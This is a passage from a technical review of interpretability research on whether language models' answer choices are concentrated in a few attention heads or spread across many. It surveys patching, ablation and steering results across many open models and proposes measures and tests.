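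High entropy is also ambiguous. A head with option scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 has an entropy of 0.26. If the head writes in the same direction at a hundredth of the strength, the scores are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0, and the entropy is almost exactly the maximum. This head would count as wavering even if it gave the same option the highest score at every token.

Two further measurements would help settle whether steadfast heads matter. The first is how often the option a head favours matches the model's final answer, compared with a head that always favours the same letter. The second is the effect of replacing the head's output with one from a run that ends in a different answer. Zhang, Deng and colleagues note that a head's influence depends on how its output connects to the final logits, which they did not estimate.

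### Choices inside a deduction

Another approach is to look at the points where the reasoning could have gone differently. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, gave four models problems made up of facts, written as letters, and numbered rules such as "If V then K". Worked examples in the prompt fixed the format, so each line of reasoning named the facts used, the rule applied and the new fact derived. The models were nearly certain of most tokens in these lines. The uncertain tokens were mainly those where a model chose which fact to use, whether to add a second one, or which rule to apply.

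For each of these choices, Nguyen and colleagues changed facts or rules in the problem so that a different token became correct. They then patched heads one at a time from the original run. Patching at the changed text identified "reading" heads, and patching at the token just before the choice identified "decision" heads. In all four models, the reading heads were in earlier layers. In Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, several reading heads were in layers 10 to 12, and the information came together in later decision heads:

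| Choice | What differs between the prompts | Layers of the later decision heads |
|---|---|---|
| Which fact to use | One of the facts | 18 and 30 |
| Whether to add a second fact | The conditions of two rules | 19 |
| Which rule to apply | The condition of one rule | 17 and 28 |

The choice of rule was the step most concentrated in a few heads. A single head in Llama raised the probability of the original rule by more than 30 percentage points on average, and the strongest heads in the Qwen models raised it by more than 12. However, the model writes the fact before it chooses the rule, so the head may only have to find a rule that has this fact as its condition. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is why so few heads are enough. It is therefore hard to tell copying from choosing within the reasoning too, because the text has already narrowed down the choice of rule.

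Head L17H24 takes part in several of these decisions. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the head with the largest effect under persuasion in Llama-3 8B has the same number. The models are different releases, so the match could be a coincidence. But the list contains at most 20 decision heads (five for each of four roles) out of 1,024, so the chance of a random match is about 2%. Patching L17H24 in one of the models on both tasks would show whether it helps choose options as well as steps in a deduction.

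Nguyen and colleagues also zeroed the top reading and decision heads for all three choices, about 3% of all heads. The accuracy of individual reasoning steps fell to nearly zero in every model, while zeroing random heads reduced it much less. MMLU accuracy also fell more than it did when they zeroed random heads, so the heads are not specific to deduction. Because the researchers zeroed the heads at every token, these results are weaker evidence about the heads' separate roles than the patching results.

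The label "decision-making" can mislead, as a study with a similar aim shows. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) split questions into subquestions and labelled each with a function, such as retrieval or decision-making. They trained a probe to predict the label from the outputs of the heads, then suppressed the heads that mattered most to the probe. In Llama-3.1 8B, only 4.55% (1 of 22) of the answers to decision-making subquestions stayed close to the original wording, compared with 90.91% (20 of 22) when they suppressed random heads. But the probe had learned to recognise the type of subquestion, not which answer the model would choose. The prompt also contained the earlier subquestions and their answers, so the heads may have been copying from those.

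### From the reasoning to the answer

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The heads that attended most from the answer to the reasoning were mainly in the middle layers, for example layers 8 to 16 of the Llama version. As the model wrote its answer, their attention moved along the reasoning in the same order. Some heads in the earliest layers also gave the reasoning a lot of attention, but only because it was long and they spread their attention almost evenly over all earlier tokens.

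Two other papers try to separate attention to content from attention to length or position. *ATTNPO* (2026) averages attention over the tokens of each reasoning step to find heads that focus on essential steps and ignore redundant ones. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) shuffles the sentences and compares the attention before and after. It differed by 0 to 6 percentage points in Qwen3-0.6B, 7 to 15 in Qwen3-8B and 7 to 19 in DeepSeek-R1. In the smallest model, attention to the reasoning evidently depends very little on its content.

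To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, Zhang, Lin and colleagues used pairs of questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. They let the model reason about both and gave the two texts matching closing phrases. They copied the residual stream at a key token in the closing phrase from one run to the other. This moved the margin up to about halfway towards its value in the other run. If the two runs' margins are equal and opposite, halfway is a tie, so an intervention of this size will flip only some answers.

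Swaps at the reasoning token faded in effect in the middle layers, at about the same depth where swaps at the answer position began to work. Information therefore seems to move from the reasoning to the answer position in these layers, roughly where the attentive heads are. However, the researchers swapped whole states, so they did not test whether those heads move the information.

The effect was larger when the reasoning ended with the answer inside a "boxed{" tag, which the final answer also uses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that an induction head may contribute here, since it copies this kind of repeated pattern. The experiment is good evidence that the answer depends on the end of the reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the earlier steps helped determine that ending.

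### An order for the tests

The written conclusion is the best place to start, because editing it requires no access to the model's internals. In the planet example, a researcher would change "(C)" to "(A)" in one version and delete the concluding sentence in another. If the answer changes to A in the first version, the heads at the answer position are following the text. If it stays at C in the second, an earlier sentence may still indicate the answer, so the researcher would then remove sentences from the end of the reasoning one at a time and force an answer after each cut.

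Zhang used forced answers in this way to find the "commit sentence", after which the probability of the correct option falls below 50% and stays there. This is a form of commitment in time, restricted to answers that turn from right to wrong. In one set of images, the commit sentence contradicted the picture in 88% of the cases that two AI judges checked. As a control, Zhang also replaced the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length. This alone lowered accuracy by up to 9.3 points when the answer followed in the same turn, but changed it by at most 2.3 points when the answer came in a new turn.

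If the edit changes the answer, the researcher can next block attention from the answer position to the conclusion by setting those attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Doing this for one head at a time shows which heads copy from the conclusion. Blocking all heads may still not change the answer. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), which blocked attention to the question, points out that the tokens in between can still attend to the blocked text and pass its content on. In the planet prompt, the word "Answer" and the colon could do this. Blocking their attention to the conclusion too would prevent this, but it disturbs more of the computation. For comparison, the researcher should also block an equal number of tokens elsewhere in the reasoning.

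The last step is to patch heads at the position where the model chose what to write. In the planet example, this is probably the token before "Mercury", since the letter follows from the planet. Zhang's results also suggest looking there, because when a model wrote a false spatial relation, a probe on a middle layer could still recover the true one at that word. The error may therefore arise between that layer and the output.

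The two runs should have the same reasoning text up to the patched token, or the swap will also transfer differences in wording. A researcher could ask for the planet closest to the Sun in one run and the third from the Sun in the other, start both replies with "The planet in question is", and patch one head at the word "is". The model should then continue writing by itself. If the patch makes it write "Earth" instead of "Mercury" and later answer D, the head influenced the choice, and the late heads copied the result as usual.

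Patching a single head may have too little effect on the answer. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, copied head outputs from Qwen2.5-0.5B's reasoning on simple maths problems into a run without reasoning, just after the words "The answer is". No single head moved the output meaningfully towards that of the run with reasoning, but a set of heads patched together did. Outputs from a different problem had a weaker effect in the same direction, and random activations did not reproduce it, so the heads carried something besides the answer to the particular problem. A patch at an earlier step needs the same two controls. The researcher should also record both what the model writes next and its forced answer, since the two responded differently in Saha Roy's diagnosis-coding study.

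## Judging whether commitment sits in a few heads or is spread out

After testing heads singly and in groups, a researcher has to judge whether the answer depends on a few heads or many. Calling a choice "localised" means little without saying how many heads account for how much of the effect, and on which prompts. It also matters whether the model can still produce the same answer without those heads. The same heads can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

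### Turning "localised" into numbers

The simplest measurement is concentration. The researcher ranks the heads on one set of prompts, swaps the top $k$ together on another set, and calculates how much of the difference between the two runs they carry across:

$$C(k) = \frac{M_{\text{top }k\text{ swapped}} - M_{\text{second}}}{M_{\text{first}} - M_{\text{second}}}$$

This is the patching score $E$ from earlier, applied to $k$ heads at once. Plotting it against $k$ gives a concentration curve. Take two invented models with 1,024 heads each:

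| Heads swapped | 1 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated model | 45% | 70% | 88% | 95% |
| Spread-out model | 4% | 10% | 28% | 70% |
| Random heads, if effects simply add up | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

*Representations in Motion* (2026) reports a curve that fits the concentrated pattern for $k$ from 1 to 30. A handful of middle-layer heads recovered most of the effect on the model's answer, while the same number of random heads recovered almost none.

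The strongest heads can carry much more of the effect than random heads even when the effect is spread out. Suppose the effects of 1,024 heads follow an exponential distribution, which has many small values and no real outliers. The ten strongest heads would still carry about 5.5% of the total, more than five times the share expected from ten random heads. The height of the curve is therefore more informative than its distance from the random line. However, if the ranking misses a strong head, the curve rises too slowly and the effect looks more spread out than it is.

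The share of the effect credited to a few heads also depends on whether it is measured in margin or probability, because probability doesn't rise in proportion to margin. If persuasion moves the correct answer's margin from +6 to −6, heads that carry 75% of this difference restore the answer's probability to 95%, while heads that carry 25% restore it to 5%. Sun and colleagues report recovered probability, so their figures aren't directly comparable with shares of a margin.

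Necessity and joint sufficiency need separate scores. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* puts both on the same scale. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in margin between two conditions, $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ the difference that remains after zeroing the chosen heads, and $\Gamma$ the change in margin when those heads take their average outputs from the opposite condition. Then

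$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

If the conditions differ by 2.0 and zeroing the heads reduces the difference to 0.5, removal is 75%. If the swap moves the margin by 1.6, recovery is 80%. It is also 80% if the swap moves the margin by 2.4, because overshooting counts as an error.

The last test is stability, or whether the heads keep their share of the effect when the wording or the task changes. Head indices don't correspond between models, so a researcher comparing model sizes can only compare how many heads are needed to carry a given share.

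### The same model with one head or twelve

The study that introduced these two scores applied them to Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, some B and some C, followed by 50 copies of A, and asked for one of two words, "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. The study compared prompts containing 50 Bs with those containing 150, and searched for up to twelve heads that carried the resulting change in margin at the last token.

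| Order of the symbols | Change in margin | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 91% | 97% |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 92% | 91% |
| Random | 3.18 | about 7 | 87% | 82% |
| All Cs first | 1.97 | 12 | 66% | 76% |

Random heads from the same layers scored at most 8% on either measure. The twelve heads in the last row meet a 70% threshold for recovery but not an 85% threshold for removal.

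Reordering the symbols changed the number of heads from one, with the Bs first, to twelve, with the Cs first. The degree of concentration is therefore a property of a particular contrast between prompts, not of the model as a whole. The single head also had a much smaller effect to account for, since the effect with the Bs first was only about an eighth as large as with the Cs first.

Eight heads selected for one ordering did not work reliably on another. Recovery ranged from 89% down to −84%, where a negative score means that the swap did worse than no swap. But the heads had some influence on ordinary language. In another task, the model read sixteen reports and had to say whether more of them supported one state, such as an item being open, than the other. Zeroing eight heads selected only on symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

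### Heads that are enough but not essential

Sometimes a group of heads can do a job that the model can also do without them. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied how a 32-billion-parameter coding model chooses what to write next. Each prompt listed two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and the model wrote the code for them in order.

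To find heads that carry the choice of the next task, the researchers copied head outputs from a prompt about one task in one programming language into a prompt about another task in a different language. They trained a mask to select as few heads as possible while making the model start the first prompt's task in the second prompt's language. The mask selected 122 heads, about 5% of the total. The researchers could usually get a correct description of the next task from these heads' outputs several tokens before the model began to write it.

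They then blocked all other heads from layer 20 upwards from reading the task description. The model could still do most of the tasks, so the 122 heads were enough when combined with the lower layers, which could still read the description. But when the researchers blocked only those 122 heads, performance stayed largely intact. It fell sharply only when they blocked a broader set of 250.

Other heads can evidently pass on the same information, much as later components make up for missing ones in self-repair. Huang and Liu found a similar asymmetry in a single head, whose output could restore one answer but not the other. For the coding model, watching 122 heads would be a reasonable way to predict what comes next, but disabling them wouldn't prevent it.

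### One effect in 22 models

Most studies of decision heads use a few models of similar size, so they can't show whether larger models spread a choice over more heads. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, ran the same experiment on 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Three were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other 19 had further training to follow instructions.

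Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the model's own turn, as Yes in one version and No in the other. The coupling is the resulting difference in the log-odds $\ell$ of Yes on the second question:

$$\kappa = \ell(\text{second answer} \mid \text{first} = \text{Yes}) - \ell(\text{second answer} \mid \text{first} = \text{No})$$

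If the second answer's log-odds are 1.5 after a Yes and 0.5 after a No, the coupling is 1.0. A negative coupling means that the first answer pushes the second the opposite way. The two versions differ in only one token, so the whole coupling comes from that token. The test used 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 subjects. The first answer changed the probability of the second by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B.

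Armstrong first looked at what the answer leaves in the residual stream. At each layer, Armstrong subtracted the state at the No token from the state at the Yes token, then averaged the differences over questions to get one shared direction. Armstrong then fixed the stream's value along this direction at its average for ordinary text, at every token in a band of layers. This left between −15% and 15% of the coupling, depending on the model. Fixing a random direction left at least 75% in all 19 instruction-tuned models.

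One direction therefore mediates the effect in every model, but the effect can still span many layers. In Llama-3.1 8B, the band ran from layer 4 to layer 20 of 32. The direction also isn't specific to earlier answers. Editing it reversed 34% of answers to single questions in Qwen3-4B and 40% in Qwen3-1.7B, even when Armstrong left the first token of the text untouched to limit side effects. In most other models, the edit reversed fewer than 10%.

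Armstrong ranked the heads by attribution patching on half of the subjects to find those that read the direction. For the other half, Armstrong copied the outputs of the ten highest-ranked heads from the Yes version into the No version at every token after the first answer. In the table, head counts come from the models' released configurations, and shares are percentages of the coupling.

| Model | Heads in model | Ten heads as share of all heads | Coupling carried by top ten | Coupling left without them |
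|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct | 336 | 3.0% | 107% | −17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 448 | 2.2% | 106% | −18% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 336 | 3.0% | 144% | −36% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 2.2% | 61% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B base | 1,152 | 0.9% | 134% | −31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 0.9% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 1,152 | 0.9% | 124% | −27% |
| Mistral 7B base | 1,024 | 1.0% | 124% | −19% |
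| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,024 | 1.0% | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 784 | 1.3% | 106% | −15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 784 | 1.3% | 41% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 1,024 | 1.0% | 79% | 15% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 672 | 1.5% | 42% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct | 2,560 | 0.4% | 58% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1 70B Instruct | 5,120 | 0.2% | 40% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | 5,120 | 0.2% | 28% | 75% |

A share above 100% means the ten heads overshoot and the remaining heads offset the excess. Ten random heads carried between −1% and 10%. The last two columns add up to between 88% and 108% in all 22 models, so removing the top ten heads took away about as much as copying them supplied. The tests of necessity and sufficiency therefore agree here, unlike in the coding model.

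Armstrong concludes that more heads read the earlier answer as models grow. The ten heads carry all of it in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, 41–79% in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28–40% in those with 70 to 72 billion. But the share doesn't fall steadily with size. It is 41–61% in the five models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, much like the 7 to 9 billion group. The two largest models ran with compressed (4-bit) weights, but this is unlikely to explain their low shares, because the same compression changed the share by at most five percentage points in five other models.

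Training also affects how concentrated commitment is. The ten heads' share is 69% in Qwen3-4B and 124% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, although both were trained from the same base model. In Mistral 7B, instruction tuning cut the share from 124% to 52% without changing the number of heads or parameters.

### Ten heads out of how many?

Ten heads are about 1% of the heads in Llama-3.1 8B but 0.2% of those in the 70B version, so comparing the share of the effect carried by the top ten makes the effect look more spread out in the larger model. In the exponential example, where the distribution of effects is the same at both sizes, that share falls by a factor of four, from 5.5% with 1,024 heads to 1.4% with 5,120. In Llama, it fell by only a factor of two, from 79% to 40%. The heads that read the earlier answer may therefore make up no larger a proportion of the network in the larger model.

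However, the number of heads can't explain all of the differences. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B both have 448 heads, but their shares are 106% and 61%. Gemma-2 9B has fewer heads than Llama-3.1 8B and a much lower share.

Plotting the share of the effect for sets of up to 50 heads would clear up much of this, because 50 is about 1% of the heads in the 70B model. Armstrong tested sets of 1 to 50 heads but reports the shares only for sets of ten. If 50 heads in the 70B model carry around 79%, the effect is as concentrated there as in the 8B model, relative to model size. An engineer monitoring the heads would still have five times as many to watch. The ranking also needs checking with real patches, because if the gradient estimate works less well in larger models, the effect would look more spread out there than it is.

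The experiment also measures only how a model reads an answer already in the conversation, which may involve more or fewer heads than choosing among options for the first time. Armstrong copied the heads at every token after the first answer, so some of them may work on the second question's text and not at the answer position, in which case they would not count as decision heads.

Heads found with one system prompt did not always have the same effect under another. Armstrong's main prompt asked the model to answer as a member of the public taking an opinion survey. Armstrong also tested six models with an ordinary assistant prompt. In five of them, the ten heads found with the survey prompt carried 52–88% of the coupling under the assistant prompt. The sixth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, looks highly localised in the table because ten heads carried the whole effect under the survey prompt. Under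 the assistant prompt, those heads carried −70%, so they pushed the second answer the wrong way.

### Steering heads that predict the preference

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* includes one of the few direct tests in which a shortlist of heads failed. For each head in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts delta, the model's running preference for yes over no, from the head's output. The best head's predictions correlated with delta at 0.97 on the basic parity task and at 0.89 to 0.94 on the other tasks. These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because they are the highest among more than a thousand heads and the researchers measured them on the same states they used for fitting.

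The researchers then took new texts and pushed the outputs of the best heads along the predictive direction. As controls, they pushed the outputs of random heads along the same direction and the outputs of the best heads in a random direction.

| Heads | Direction of the push | Mean shift in delta | Median shift | Shifts in the intended direction | Preferred answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
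| Best predictors | Predictive | 0.026 | 0.026 | 60% | 0.9% |
| Random | Predictive | 0.070 | 0.025 | 63% | 1.0% |
| Best predictors | Random | −0.020 | −0.002 | 49% | 1.0% |

The mean shift from random heads was almost three times that from the best predictors, but the medians were nearly equal, so a few large shifts must have raised the random heads' mean. The researchers call the experiment exploratory. They take it as a sign that the preference is spread over many heads, and that a head's predictive accuracy is not the same as its influence.

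The intervention was too weak to show whether the preference depends on a few important heads or is spread across many that each matter little. About 1% of preferences changed under all three conditions, including the one where the push had no meaningful direction. These were probably near-ties that almost any disturbance could have changed.

A companion experiment confirms how weak the method was. The researchers pushed the whole residual stream at the last token after layer 24, again along a predictive direction. At the highest strength, delta shifted by 0.115 on average, about 4% of the average margin of 2.58. The preferred answer changed in 1.6% of cases, and none of the written answers flipped. Yet the residual stream must carry the preference in the last layers, because the model computes its output from it. A failure to flip answers therefore doesn't show that a component doesn't carry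 the preference.

Swaps between real runs can have far larger effects. When Sun and colleagues copied the output of one head in Qwen3-4B on the BBQ questions, the margin moved by 11.3, more than 400 times the median shift here. The task and model release were different, and most answers still didn't change, but a difference of that size suggests the steering barely affected what the heads normally do.

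A stronger version of the test would use two parity questions that differ by one in a single number, so that one total is even and the other odd. The researcher would first check that the method works by swapping the whole residual stream between the two replies, at the same point in the template and in a layer late enough to reverse delta. Swapping the top 1, 3, 10 and 50 heads would then give a concentration curve. If the full swap reversed delta but swapping the top 50 heads barely changed it, that would be good evidence that the preference is spread out.

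The finding that prediction is a poor guide to influence is more believable because it agrees with the results on probes, but this experiment adds little support for it.

### The case for a few heads

The best evidence for a small number of decision heads comes from work on persuasion. Sun and colleagues found one or two heads with unusually large effects in each of four model families, and those heads still played a leading role when the task changed to selecting documents. Saha Roy's work on diagnosis codes also supports this, since removing eight of Qwen3-14B's 1,600 heads reduced the margin by 62–78%. Armstrong's figure for the same model is similar, at 60% for ten heads, although the tasks have little in common.

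The persuasion results come only from cases where the appeal worked, and the swaps can't detect heads that support the correct answer equally in both prompts. There could be hundreds of such heads. Testing more models wouldn't fix either problem.

The claim that a few heads fix the answer would be wrong if the persuasion heads did little in ordinary questions. A researcher could test this by exchanging two options in an unfiltered set of questions, swapping the top ten heads at the answer position, and then swapping more, up to a hundred. If ten heads accounted for only 20% of the margin and the share kept rising as more were swapped, the persuasion heads would either specifically handle outside influence or be one contributor among many.

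### The case for a spread-out choice

The strongest evidence that commitment is spread out comes from Armstrong's largest models. Removing the ten top-ranked heads leaves most of the coupling in place, and copying those heads transfers less than half of it. Causal head gating supports the same view by a different method, since most heads helped with a task in some training runs but few did in all of them. The 45 components that carry the answer in Chinchilla and the spare routes in the coding model also fit this view. The arithmetic study by Agarwal and colleagues fits it too, since no single attention head accounted for the sign the model wrote.

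Much of this evidence also includes heads that may only affect the format or strengthen an answer already present. Many heads could therefore contribute even if only a few determine which answer the model gives.

The view that commitment is spread out would be weakened if a small proportion of heads in a 70-billion-parameter model carried nearly all of the margin between two answers. Fifty of 5,120 heads would be a fair limit, and they should be chosen by actual patching rather than by gradients. Removing them would also have to reduce the margin by about as much, with later heads held at their ordinary outputs to prevent self-repair. The result should hold for more than one system prompt, given how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 behaved.

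### Many gather, a few route, many amplify

Both sets of findings could be right if they describe different stages of the computation. In that case, many components collect evidence from the prompt, a few heads use it to bring one option to the answer position, and many later components strengthen that option. Olmo fits the last two stages, with one main head in layer 24 and amplification in later layers. In Llama-3, Sun and colleagues traced the decision head's attention back to earlier heads that read the appeal.

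The coding model shows a similar division on a larger scale. When Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the 250 heads' keys and values for the task description with those from another prompt, the model wrote the other prompt's next task about 94% of the time. Replacing only the queries, which seem to encode what the model has already done, produced the predicted task about 57% of the time, compared with 3% for random heads. The choice of task therefore depends on both where these heads attend and what they read there. Since 250 heads are involved, the middle stage may be spread across many heads in this model.

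Unlike the other two accounts, this one predicts that if a researcher draws separate concentration curves for early, middle and late layers, the curve for the middle layers will be the steepest. It also predicts that swapping the top heads in the middle layers will change the model's answer, and that the late heads will then amplify the new answer. Armstrong's ten heads come from a single ranking over all layers and tokens, which may mix the stages together. This account would predict a low share for the top ten from such a mixture, so those results don't count against it.

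A researcher could make this account fit almost any result by calling inconvenient heads gatherers or amplifiers after the fact. To avoid this, the researcher should fix the boundaries between the stages in advance, using patches of the whole residual stream. The account would then fail if the middle curve were no steeper than the others. It would also fail if the model's answer still changed with the evidence while the researcher held the routing heads' outputs fixed, or if the late heads restored the original answer after the routing heads had switched to another one.
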